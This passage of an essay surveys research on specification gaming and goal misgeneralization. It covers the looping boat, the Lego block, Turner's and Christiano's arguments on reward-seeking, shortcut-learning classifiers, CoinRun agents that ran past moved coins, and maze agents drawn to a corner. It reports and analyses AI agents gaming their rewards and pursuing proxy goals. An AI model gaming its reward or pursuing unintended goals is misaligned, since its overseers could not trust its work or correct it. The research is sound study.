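Both behaviours arose during training and scored well under the reward function as written, so they pass the score test for reward misspecification. Researchers had no reason to relabel them because of the new hypotheses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records the boat's failure as "post-deployment", but the agent learned to circle during training.

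*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper that still cites the boat, makes the diagnosis precise. Let J(π) be the average total of the true reward that policy π earns, and J̃(π) the average total of the proxy reward used in its place. The proxy is open to gaming if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) but J(π) > J(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ improves the proxy score and worsens the true one. For the boat, π could be finishing the race and π′ circling in the lagoon. The definition compares two reward functions over a set of policies. It has no term for what an agent wants, or for how a network computes its actions.

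Recent teaching material uses the Lego block in the same way. In *AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna ask students to classify it by two criteria: whether the training data were incorrect, and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. Specification gaming must meet both. Rewarding a flipped block is incorrect feedback, so the example counts as specification gaming. But competent pursuit of any goal meets the second criterion, and students don't have to identify the goal.

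### What a high score leaves open

Before the split, many people also concluded from these examples that the agent wanted its reward and had found an easy way to get it. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a November 2018 post on Jason Kottke's blog, described the agents on Krakovna's list as taking the easiest path to their goals, and connected them to philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the Earth into paperclips.

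The boat's score is equally good evidence for at least two other accounts. The agent might pursue the green blocks that serve as targets, whether or not they pay. Or it might have no goal beyond its habits, and simply respond to familiar views of the lagoon by steering left or right. These accounts lead to different predictions once someone changes the game after training:

| Change to the game | Agent that pursues reward | Agent that pursues green blocks | Agent with a steering routine |
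|---|---|---|---|
| The blocks move to another part of the lagoon | Follows the blocks | Follows the blocks | Circles in the old place |
| The blocks stop paying, and the agent can tell | Looks for points elsewhere | Keeps hitting blocks | Keeps circling |
| The finish line pays more than the blocks, and the agent can tell | Heads for the finish | Keeps hitting blocks | Keeps circling |

OpenAI didn't report any such test. Its post was a warning about reward design, and the training behaviour was enough evidence for that. A simple experiment for the Lego arm would be to start with the red block already upside down. An agent pursuing the reward, or a high bottom face, would leave the block as it was. One that had learned only to flip blocks would turn it the right way up and lose the reward.

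With the two new hypotheses, researchers could still conclude that the reward was faulty, but they could no longer infer what goal the agent had learned. If an agent trained on a correct reward may learn some other goal that happened to earn reward, then so may an agent trained on a faulty one. The designers' mistake was to reward the boat for hitting green blocks, but the boat may have learned the goal of hitting the blocks rather than the goal of getting points.

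### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent probably does not aim at reward at all. The argument starts from what reward does in training. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the learning algorithm updates the network's parameters θ after an action a in state s by a rule such as

θ ← θ + α R ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

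Here α is a small step size, R is the reward that followed, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. Reward determines how far the parameters move in that direction, and it isn't normally an input to the policy. Turner concluded that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and that we shouldn't think of it as describing what the agent wants.

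In Turner's example, a robot learns to put trash in a bin while a person presses a reward button after each success. The computations active just before each reward concern trash, bins and grasping, so training strengthens those. Training doesn't strengthen plans to press the button, because the robot never carried one out. If the robot later discovers that the button produces reward, it would have a reason to seize the button only if it already wanted reward. Similarly, training strengthened whatever computations steered the boat towards the blocks, and these need not have represented points.

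If Turner is right, understanding the reward function does not tell us what the agent is optimizing for, even when training goes well, contrary to Leike and colleagues' remark. The argument is weaker for programs that choose each move by searching for the highest predicted reward, because reward is directly part of how they choose.

Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task. The two policies differ whenever the person giving the reward makes a mistake, and the reward-seeking policy does better in those cases. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the system's parameters, should therefore tend to select the reward-seeking policy over time.

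Turner's argument is about which computations are active when reward arrives, while Christiano's is about which policies would earn the most reward. The two arguments differ on whether training ever produces a reward-seeking policy to reinforce. If the agent never acts to get reward, the higher score it would earn by doing so has no effect on its parameters. But an agent that knows a lot about its own training could easily think of seeking reward, and a few successes might be enough to reinforce the behaviour.

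Turner has the better case about the boat. A game-playing network from 2016 had no information about OpenAI's training setup that it could use to work out what would be rewarded, so Christiano's condition isn't met. But Turner's argument makes only one of the three accounts less likely. It gives no reason to think the agent was pursuing green blocks rather than following a steering routine. Only an experiment of the kind in the table could provide one.

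### Rulers, snow and hospitals

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a probability. It usually learns through supervised training, in which an algorithm compares its answers with correct labels and adjusts the network to reduce the errors. Three well-known classifiers learned to rely on cues their designers didn't intend.

In 2018 Akhila Narla and colleagues noticed that a skin lesion classifier they were developing was more likely to judge a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. In their data, lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant. The presence of a ruler therefore helped predict malignancy in training, even though adding one to a photograph doesn't change whether the lesion is malignant.

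Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) created the snow case deliberately, to test a method for showing which parts of an image led to a prediction. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there wasn't. They then showed its predictions on ten new pictures to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom trusted the model. Only 3 still did after seeing which parts of the images it used.

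John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other, and a network could tell the two systems' X-rays apart almost perfectly. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. The pneumonia network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would have given 0.861 on the original two.

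The objective in each of these cases rewarded the correct label and would have penalized a classifier for calling a harmless mole malignant. By the score test, the errors are therefore not reward misspecification in the narrow sense. Shah and colleagues, including Krakovna, present such cases as goal misgeneralization in their 2022 paper.

The snow and X-ray cases weren't reclassified, because the researchers who reported them had never blamed the objective. Ribeiro and colleagues presented the snow case as an example of a model that shouldn't be trusted despite its accurate predictions, and Zech and colleagues wrote about confounding and poor performance at new hospitals. Machine learning researchers therefore already had another explanation for both cases. Of the three examples, only the ruler had been on the specification gaming list.

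### The ruler's entry on the list

The ruler case was on Krakovna's list by November 2018. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) mentions it among the list's examples, and Kottke's post quotes the entry. Both also mention a second classifier, meant to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The two kinds alternated during training, so the network learned the order instead of how to tell the mushrooms apart.

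The ruler is missing from later copies of the list. One copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has an entry from 2021 and still includes the boat, the Lego block and the mushrooms. Its header links to a separate list of goal misgeneralization examples. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues announced such a list in October 2022, in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, and invited submissions. Another copy, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has entries from 2023 and includes the boat and the block but not the mushrooms.

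These copies don't show that Krakovna moved the ruler, and later the mushrooms, to the new list once a better category existed. Other people made the copies, which carry no edit history and may leave out rows. The 2023 copy also lacks the entry for a robot vacuum cleaner that earned reward for speed, lost it for hitting its bumper sensors, and learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. That is a plain case of a faulty reward, so an entry could disappear without anyone reclassifying it. Krakovna also checked whether submissions fitted the definition, and may have dropped the ruler for failing that check before the term goal misgeneralization existed.

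Some of the examples that remained are also evidence against a systematic transfer. Both copies include an image classifier, produced by a genetic algorithm, that inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. Like the ruler detector, it gave correct answers by relying on a cue that would fail elsewhere.

The 2023 copy shows how easily one can file such a case either way. It describes most entries by an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. For the hard-drive classifier, the intended goal is to classify images by content, and the misspecified goal is to classify them correctly. One could treat the ruler the same way by writing "judge the lesion by its appearance" as the intended goal. But if the intended goal is just to identify cancer, it matches the training objective. The copy is headed "Goal Misgeneralisation", although its opening text defines specification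 gaming and attributes it to a poorly specified objective.

No entry's label visibly changed across these copies. The firmest finding is that the ruler was on the list in 2018 but missing from two later copies, for unknown reasons.

### Whether a classifier has a goal

*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by researchers who worked on the 2022 paper, stresses that goal misgeneralization is not limited to reinforcement learning. The 2022 definition doesn't require an internal goal, so a classifier with no plans or desires can meet it, but only if the classifier is capable of the intended goal and behaves consistently with a different one.

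The wolf classifier comes closest. It answered "wolf" for a husky in snow and "husky" for a wolf without snow, as a good snow detector would. A commenter on the Hackaday article described a network for locating basketballs that had learned to guess the top middle of the picture, because so many of the photographs showed people dunking. That behaviour also fits a goal, if "answer top middle" counts as one, but unlike detecting snow, it takes so little skill that Shah and colleagues' requirement for their examples would exclude it.

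The skin classifier fits less well, because Narla and colleagues reported only that rulers made a malignant verdict more likely. Suppose it scores each lesion by its appearance, adds 2 points if there is a ruler, and calls the lesion malignant if the total is above zero. With a ruler, a clearly harmless mole would go from −3 to −1 and still be called benign, while a doubtful one would go from −1 to 1 and be called malignant. A system with the goal of finding rulers would have called both malignant. This one behaves as though its goal were still to identify cancer, but it wrongly treats rulers as evidence of it.

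Described that way, the failure belongs in the category that Amodei and colleagues set aside for distribution shift in 2016, in which the objective is correct but the system's beliefs are wrong. When an agent acts over many steps, researchers can sometimes tell a wrong goal from a wrong belief by blocking its path or showing it new information, and seeing what it keeps trying to reach. A classifier gives only one answer per picture. Its answers can show which features it uses, but not whether it has the goal of finding snow or the belief that snow means wolf, because both predict the same answers.

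*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a difference between the two fields. In supervised learning, it is hard to separate failures of capability from failures of goals. The paper mentions the dispute over adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether these expose a defect or a real pattern that the classifier has learned to use. The paper's comparison between agents and devices could be extended to the wolf classifier. The rule "if snow, then wolf" would predict the classifier's answers as well as any goal could, so there would be little reason to prefer the agent explanation.

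The X-ray network is the weakest of the three examples because its failure looks more like a loss of capability than the competent pursuit of another goal. When all the X-rays come from a single new hospital, recognizing the hospital no longer helps the network rank them. It gets worse at detecting pneumonia, and there is no other task that it performs well instead. The clue that misled it, however, is as clear as the ruler or the snow.

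## CoinRun: the agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. An agent that reliably collected the coin in training ran past it when researchers put the coin somewhere else.

### A benchmark with the coin in one place

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun in 2018 to measure generalization. Stationary and moving obstacles lie between the character and the coin, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 timesteps.

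They kept the game simple so that existing algorithms could learn to play almost perfectly, given enough levels and time. One of their agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels and encountered about 2 million different ones, all with the coin at the far right. A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) included a revised CoinRun in Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate their own levels. According to the paper, the CoinRun generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles. The paper does not list the coin's position among the things that vary.

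One variant of the game, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins at random across the platforms. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. An agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so running to the right is not enough. Cobbe and colleagues found this variant much harder and trained each agent on it for 2 billion timesteps, compared with 256 million for most agents on the ordinary game. But they trained and tested on each variant separately, so they never tested an agent trained with the coin at the end on scattered coins.

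Suppose one reward function, R, gives 10 points for touching the coin and another, R′, gives 10 points for reaching the end of the level. In the ordinary game, the two give the same reward at almost the same moment on every training level, so no number of additional levels of the same kind would distinguish them.

### What the network seemed to value in 2020

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked inside a network they had trained to play CoinRun. After about 2 billion timesteps of training, it failed only about one level in 200. The network had no memory and took in a single image of 64 by 64 pixels. It had two outputs. The actor, or policy, gave a probability for each of nine actions. The critic, or value function, estimated how likely the network was to complete the level, with later success counting for slightly less.

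To find out which objects affected the critic, they used a method called integrated gradients. Let A(x) stand for the activations of one hidden layer when the network sees image x, and let F be the rest of the computation, from that layer to the value estimate. The method raises the activations gradually from zero to their actual level and records how much each contributes to the change in the estimate:

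attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries. The contributions add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), so the method divides all of the estimate above the baseline F(0) among the activations. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the activations into a few features, some of which corresponded to recognizable objects, such as buzzsaws, enemies and coins. Coins usually made a positive contribution, which the researchers described as "good news" for the agent.

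One of the network's mistakes fit this interpretation. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall, the network misclassified it as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent for one timestep.

Hilton and colleagues didn't claim that the agent wanted the coin. They pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so training can't determine how the critic divides the credit between them. In their toy example, the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The table includes a third possibility, in which the critic adds nothing for the coin, and shows what each critic would do if the coin and the wall appeared separately.

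| On the screen | Coin +1, wall +1 | Coin +3, wall −1 | Coin 0, wall +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and end wall | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Coin alone | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| End wall alone | +1 | −1 | +2 |

Only the first row occurs in training. A positive attribution therefore shows that the critic uses the coin as a sign that success is near, but not that the agent would take a detour to reach a coin, which depends on the actor.

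For two kinds of hazard, Hilton and colleagues checked their interpretation by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature from its computations, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its other losses hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. They reported no such edit for the coin. If the agent had still completed its levels when it could no longer detect coins, that would have shown that it didn't need to see the coin to reach it.

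### Moving the coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper that later named goal misgeneralization, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the Procgen game CoinRun for 200 million timesteps. Each level had a coin at its right-hand end, worth a reward of 10. The paper then tested the agent in levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach.

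The agent still jumped over chasms and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, and otherwise continued to the end of the level, where it received no reward. Koch and colleagues concluded that the agent's capabilities had generalized but its objective had not. They described the goal it had learned as reaching the far right end of the level.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed randomly. They counted a failure of objective when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, and a failure of capability when it died or got stuck before reaching either. Failures of objective became rarer as the percentage of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, pointed out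 in a comment on the results that placing the coin randomly in even 2 percent of levels had cut these failures to about a third.

Shimi also noticed that capability failures had become more frequent, and suggested that these agents had learned that they must do something more complicated than go right but weren't yet competent enough to do it. Alternatively, an agent that turns aside for a coin may meet more hazards than one that takes the usual route. Either way, a change that improved the agents' goal seems to have also caused more capability failures. This fits Rohin Shah's comment on Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), in which he expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and larger models, without a clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives.

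### Correcting the 2020 reading

The new result seemed to conflict with the positive attribution for coins, but the network that Hilton and colleagues had studied might have been one that did pursue the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post about the experiments by Jack Koch (under the username jbkjr) and Langosco (2021), reported a direct check. They put the published network from 2020 into the levels with the moved coin. Just like their own agent, it ran on to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into the coin.

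They also applied the 2020 tools to the new levels. The coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate. None of the features they extracted from these levels detected coins independently of their surroundings, and several responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was sensitive to coins in some way they couldn't identify. A graph of the critic's estimate during a single run showed a clearer pattern. The estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall on the right.

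Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the 2020 article, replied that there was no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. The reply then raised several problems with the new analysis of the network:

- The 2020 network had trained on the original CoinRun, which paints two small squares in the corner of the image to show the character's speed. The 2021 levels came from the Procgen version, which leaves them out. The network was therefore further from its training conditions than jbkjr and Langosco may have realized.
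- They had used the new levels both to choose the most important features and to compute the attributions. The coin feature might still have contributed to the estimate, but too weakly for the method to select it.
- If the coin feature did matter less in the new levels, this could be because it responded less to coins or because the later layers gave its response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
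- The sample images that illustrate each feature are the most extreme ones. Coins may appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

The missing squares may matter because, in the 2020 article, the feature that detected coins also responded strongly to the speed squares when the character was moving right at full speed. Coins also never appeared on the left half of the screen in training. The character is always in the centre, so a coin that it has run past is on the left. The change in the attributions could therefore partly reflect these unfamiliar images, even if the critic still gave some value to an ordinary coin.

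None of this weakens the behavioural result. Koch and colleagues' own agent trained without the speed squares and also ran past the coin, so the squares' absence can't explain its behaviour. The 2020 attributions described reasonably well how the critic worked in training, but they were a poor guide to what the actor would do when the coin moved.

### The actor and the critic

The two outputs can come apart because they do different jobs. During training, the critic's estimate V helps to judge each action. If an action takes the game from state s to state s′ and earns reward r, the simplest version of the comparison is

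δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount, 0.999 in these experiments. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic had expected, and training makes the action more likely. After training, the actor chooses actions without consulting the critic, so the agent can head for places to which its own critic gives a low value.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues studied the two parts separately. They examined the critic's estimates over 950 images, a much firmer basis than the single run in the 2021 post, and found that the critic assigned more value to the wall at the end of the level than to the coin. Their attribution maps supported this finding, although they cautioned that the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

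A further experiment made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but the CoinRun agent passed through it in all 114 trials. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to expect reward near the wall.

Both proxies work perfectly in training, where moving right leads to the wall and the wall is next to the coin. They also suit what the critic and the actor each have to do. The critic has to predict how soon a reward will arrive, and a long wall coming into view is a good sign that it will be soon. The actor only has to pick the next move, so it needs to detect obstacles but can usually go right whatever the distance to the end. Koch and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that training favoured moving right because it is simple in terms of actions.

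The usual description of the agent's goal, reaching the end of the level, fits the critic better than the actor, and only the actor controls behaviour. "Move right and avoid obstacles" is also close to the kind of fixed rule that counts as a device without a goal under Koch and colleagues' formal definition. The 114 trials are evidence against the goal that most accounts of CoinRun give the agent, although its skill at avoiding obstacles makes it natural to speak of some goal. The trials also show that it can be a mistake to assume a network has a single goal.

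### The invisible coin

An agent that runs past most coins may still be slightly attracted to them. The share of coins it collects isn't enough to tell, because an agent crossing the whole level will hit many by accident. That share has to be compared with the share it would collect if it couldn't see the coins.

Shah and colleagues made this comparison when they repeated the experiment at DeepMind, using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They trained an agent with the coin at the end, then tested it over 1,000 episodes with the coin elsewhere, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible. The average rewards were nearly identical, so the agent earned them by running into the coin by chance on its way to the end. The replication shows that the failure didn't depend on the original algorithm or on the lack of memory.

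They then varied the training levels. In one version, the coin appeared at random 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way through the level, so about two thirds of the levels had the coin slightly before the end. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level, even though no training level had one in the first or middle part.

Two other comparisons suggest that training with the coin in a fixed place may leave the agent slightly attracted to it. Koch and colleagues added a baseline with an invisible coin to the 2022 version of their paper, and even the agent that had never trained with a moved coin missed the coin less often than that baseline. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels,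 compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down.

With 50,000 levels, the margin of error on the agent's score is less than half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, which keeps it alive long enough to run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues thought this could plausibly explain the whole 3.63 points. In one level they examined, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Of the three comparisons, DeepMind's best isolates the coin's effect, because it changes only whether the coin is visible, not the agent's other skills. If the coin attracts the standard agent at all, the effect is small.

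The accidental collisions also show how small an incentive was needed to change what the agents learned. Suppose a policy of always running right collects a moved coin 59 percent of the time. If the coin moves in 2 percent of training levels, that policy misses it in 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 percent, of all levels. The policy loses less than a hundredth of the available reward, yet this was enough to remove about two thirds of the failures of objective in Koch and colleagues' experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved that a proxy can survive when the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. Their proof covers the worst case, and CoinRun with 2 percent of coins moved was evidently not close to it.

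### No earlier diagnosis to correct

Unlike the boat race, CoinRun had no earlier diagnosis to revise. Cobbe and colleagues attributed poor results on new levels to overfitting and found no fault with the reward. Hilton and colleagues treated their agent as a strong player with occasional lapses. No one appears to have listed CoinRun as specification gaming or reward misspecification before 2021. There was also no unwanted behaviour to list, because it appears only when the coin is moved.

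The hypothesis came before the experiment. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described an agent that learns to reach red things in mazes where all the doors are red. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently thought of demonstrating such a failure, and their co-author Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun experiment. In their post, jbkjr and Langosco hoped the experiment would do for inner alignment what the boat race had done for reward specification. The researchers therefore built the example to illustrate an existing category, and it tested a prediction, whereas the boat race was an old observation.

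Running to the end without the coin earns nothing under the training reward, so by the score test, the reward clearly didn't favour this behaviour.

CoinRun does count as a specification failure under the broad definition that Krakovna and colleagues gave on DeepMind's website in 2020, because the decision to put the coin at the end of every level left the task unclear. If the experiment had appeared in April 2020, it could have gone on the list of specification gaming examples without stretching the published definition, although the agent did not satisfy the literal reward in the levels where it failed.

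The broader view has some merit. Koch and colleagues acknowledged that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when nothing in training distinguished it from the end of the level. A person who watched only the training levels and didn't know what coins usually mean in video games might also conclude that the aim was to get to the right. Koch and colleagues replied that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that realistic environments are likely to contain many similar proxies.

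### Wentworth and Hubinger on outer alignment

Researchers had argued about this sort of case a few months before the CoinRun experiment. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth claimed that if training fully optimizes its objective, every failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure, whether or not the trained system is itself an optimizer.

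Wentworth defined outer alignment as a relation between two performances. The training objective is outer aligned if every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. Let π* be a policy that does best in training:

π* = argmax_π E_train[Σ r_t]

where r_t is the reward at time t and the average runs over training situations. Now suppose that training produces a policy that misbehaves in deployment. Either that policy is one of the best in training or it isn't. If it is, then the training objective gives its highest score to a policy that nobody wants, which is an outer alignment failure. If it isn't, then the learning algorithm failed to find the best policy. On this view, inner alignment is a separate problem only in the second case, for example if a learned optimizer exploits a weakness in the algorithm that trains it.

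Wentworth illustrated the distinction with evolution. Birth control pills didn't exist in the environment where humans evolved, so natural selection couldn't act on people's wish to use them, and Wentworth classed this as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth classed masturbation as an inner alignment failure because it was possible all along and presumably wasted some effort, so a more thorough selection process would have removed it.

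By Wentworth's argument, CoinRun is an outer alignment failure, because running right and avoiding obstacles was close to the best possible policy in training but was not what anyone wanted when the coin moved.

One commenter objected that deployment always differs somewhat from training, so almost every problem would count as outer misalignment. Wentworth answered that training and deployment needn't be identical, because a training procedure can be robust to the differences that matter. Another commenter gave a more extreme example, in which somebody adds a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. Some policy will behave well on inputs with a 0 and badly on inputs with a 1, so on Wentworth's definition even this trivial label creates an outer alignment failure.

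Evan Hubinger, whose definition Wentworth had meant to use, replied that his definition was different. Hubinger calls an objective function outer aligned if all models that are optimal for it, "in the limit of perfect optimization and unlimited data", are aligned. The data include the situations the system will meet in deployment, so outer alignment depends on the objective and not on the choice of training levels. For CoinRun, the unlimited data would include levels with the coin in the middle, where an optimal policy for the coin reward would also collect the coin. The reward is therefore outer aligned by Hubinger's definition, and the failure must have another cause.

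Wentworth objected to the phrase "unlimited data". More data from the same distribution doesn't help if deployment differs from it. In CoinRun, for example, even endless levels with the coin at the end wouldn't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. It also isn't enough for every situation to appear once in the data. A system that maximizes an average will accept losses in rare situations to do better in common ones, so the best policy depends on how often each occurs. Hubinger answered that in reinforcement learning one can ask for the policy that is optimal in the environment the system will face.

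In an update to the post, Wentworth traced the disagreement to definitions. Hubinger and others excluded generalization errors from outer alignment. Wentworth now accepted this division as reasonable but thought the names were misleading. Wentworth restated the argument to say that outer alignment, full optimization and no generalization error together guarantee alignment. This also implied that generalization errors need attention whether or not the trained system is a mesa-optimizer. CoinRun later supported this, since researchers could produce and fix the failure without determining whether the network ran any internal search.

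The choice between the two definitions affects where one looks for a remedy. Any reward function that gave the same rewards in the training levels would have produced the same agent, yet calling CoinRun an outer alignment failure suggests improving the objective. Koch and colleagues, and later DeepMind, changed the levels but not the reward, and in both cases this was enough. Hubinger's division fits these repairs better because it separates what needed changing from what didn't. Wentworth's definition is useful because it shows that the fault was in the training set-up before the agent had learned anything.

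### Two hypotheses about the reward

Changing the training levels requires someone to think, before training, of moving the coin. Armstrong and colleagues instead tried to have the agent detect after training that its reward was ambiguous.

CoinRun can be seen as a choice between two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. Training gives no reason to prefer either, so a cautious agent should consider both.

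Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, and the paper only outlines it. The agent first trained with the coin at the end and recorded which situations earned reward. It then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, moving mainly to the right and saving images from the first 50 timesteps. ACE compared the two sets of images and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one that matched getting to the right and one that matched getting the coin.

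The researchers tried two ways of using these hypotheses. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. If touching the coin ends the level, as in the original game, an agent can fully satisfy both hypotheses only by running to the end first and then coming back for the coin. The other agent used a single human choice between two images, one scoring highly under each hypothesis, to identify the real aim. It then trained for 100,000 more timesteps in the new levels, with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

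| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, random moves to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with the human's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That is correct for the gain over the baseline, but the best agent collected only about a fifth more coins in total than the standard agent, and it still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed to the left of some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them.

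The title's claim to have solved goal misgeneralization goes further than this evidence. The method worked on one game with two obvious candidate goals, and the agent had access to the new levels before the test. A short list that includes the intended goal would be harder to produce in an environment with hundreds of proxies. Shah and colleagues had suggested a similar strategy, in which a system keeps every function that fits its training and defers to humans where the functions disagree. They warned that the system may become too cautious if it requires all the functions to agree.

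The experiment also bears on whether the original failure meets Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that a system could quickly learn to pursue the intended goal in the new situation. The extra 100,000 timesteps were 0.05% of the 200 million the standard agent had needed. The ACE agent differs from the standard agent, and some of its gain may come from better play in general. But the result suggests that an agent that can already run, jump and avoid monsters needs little further training to turn back for a coin.

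## Mazes and keys: what kind of goal was learned

The CoinRun agent's goal was hard to state exactly because its actor and critic had learned different proxies. The same difficulty arises with three other agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which all navigate mazes. Researchers have since studied the internals of one agent's network, repeated another of the experiments with more than a thousand agents, and tried new ways of choosing training levels.

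### Cheese in the corner

In the Procgen game Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in a randomly generated maze. The cheese is normally at a random spot, but Langosco and colleagues, using an idea of Evan Hubinger's, trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they tested the agent with the cheese placed at random, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The corner was a perfect proxy in training because the cheese was there in every level. At least two descriptions of the learned goal fit the result: reaching the corner, or moving up and right wherever possible. In 2021 the researchers grouped this agent with the CoinRun agent and said both had replaced their reward with a simple direction of movement, but in the 2022 paper they described this agent's proxy as a location. The later description fits better because the way to the corner of a maze often leads down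 or left, so an agent that only moved up and right would get stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random place within a region in the top right, and widened the region step by step from 1 square across to 16. This made the corner an imperfect proxy, because an agent that went straight to the corner would often miss the cheese. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

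Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. It is less so given that an agent can head for the top right and look for the cheese once it gets there. Even with the wider region, this strategy finds the cheese in every training level, usually without much of a detour, so training does little to change it.

### Inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a region 5 squares across. The network has 3.5 million parameters, and the largest mazes are 25 squares across. They ran it in new mazes with the cheese outside the training region, and kept the 5,239 runs that had a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split.

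The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these runs, so it can't simply have had the goal of reaching the corner. To find out when it went for the cheese, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

P(cheese) = σ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all negative, so the network was less likely to pursue the cheese as each distance grew. The formula predicted its choice correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one.

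They also concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. Their evidence is the effect of x₃. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. But this is the least secure of the three effects. Dropping x₃ from the formula lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, while dropping x₁ lowers it by 6.5. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on 13 networks, with training regions from 3 to 15 squares across. The effects of x₁ and x₂ were negative in all of them, but the effect of x₃ was zero in three and slightly positive in a fourth.

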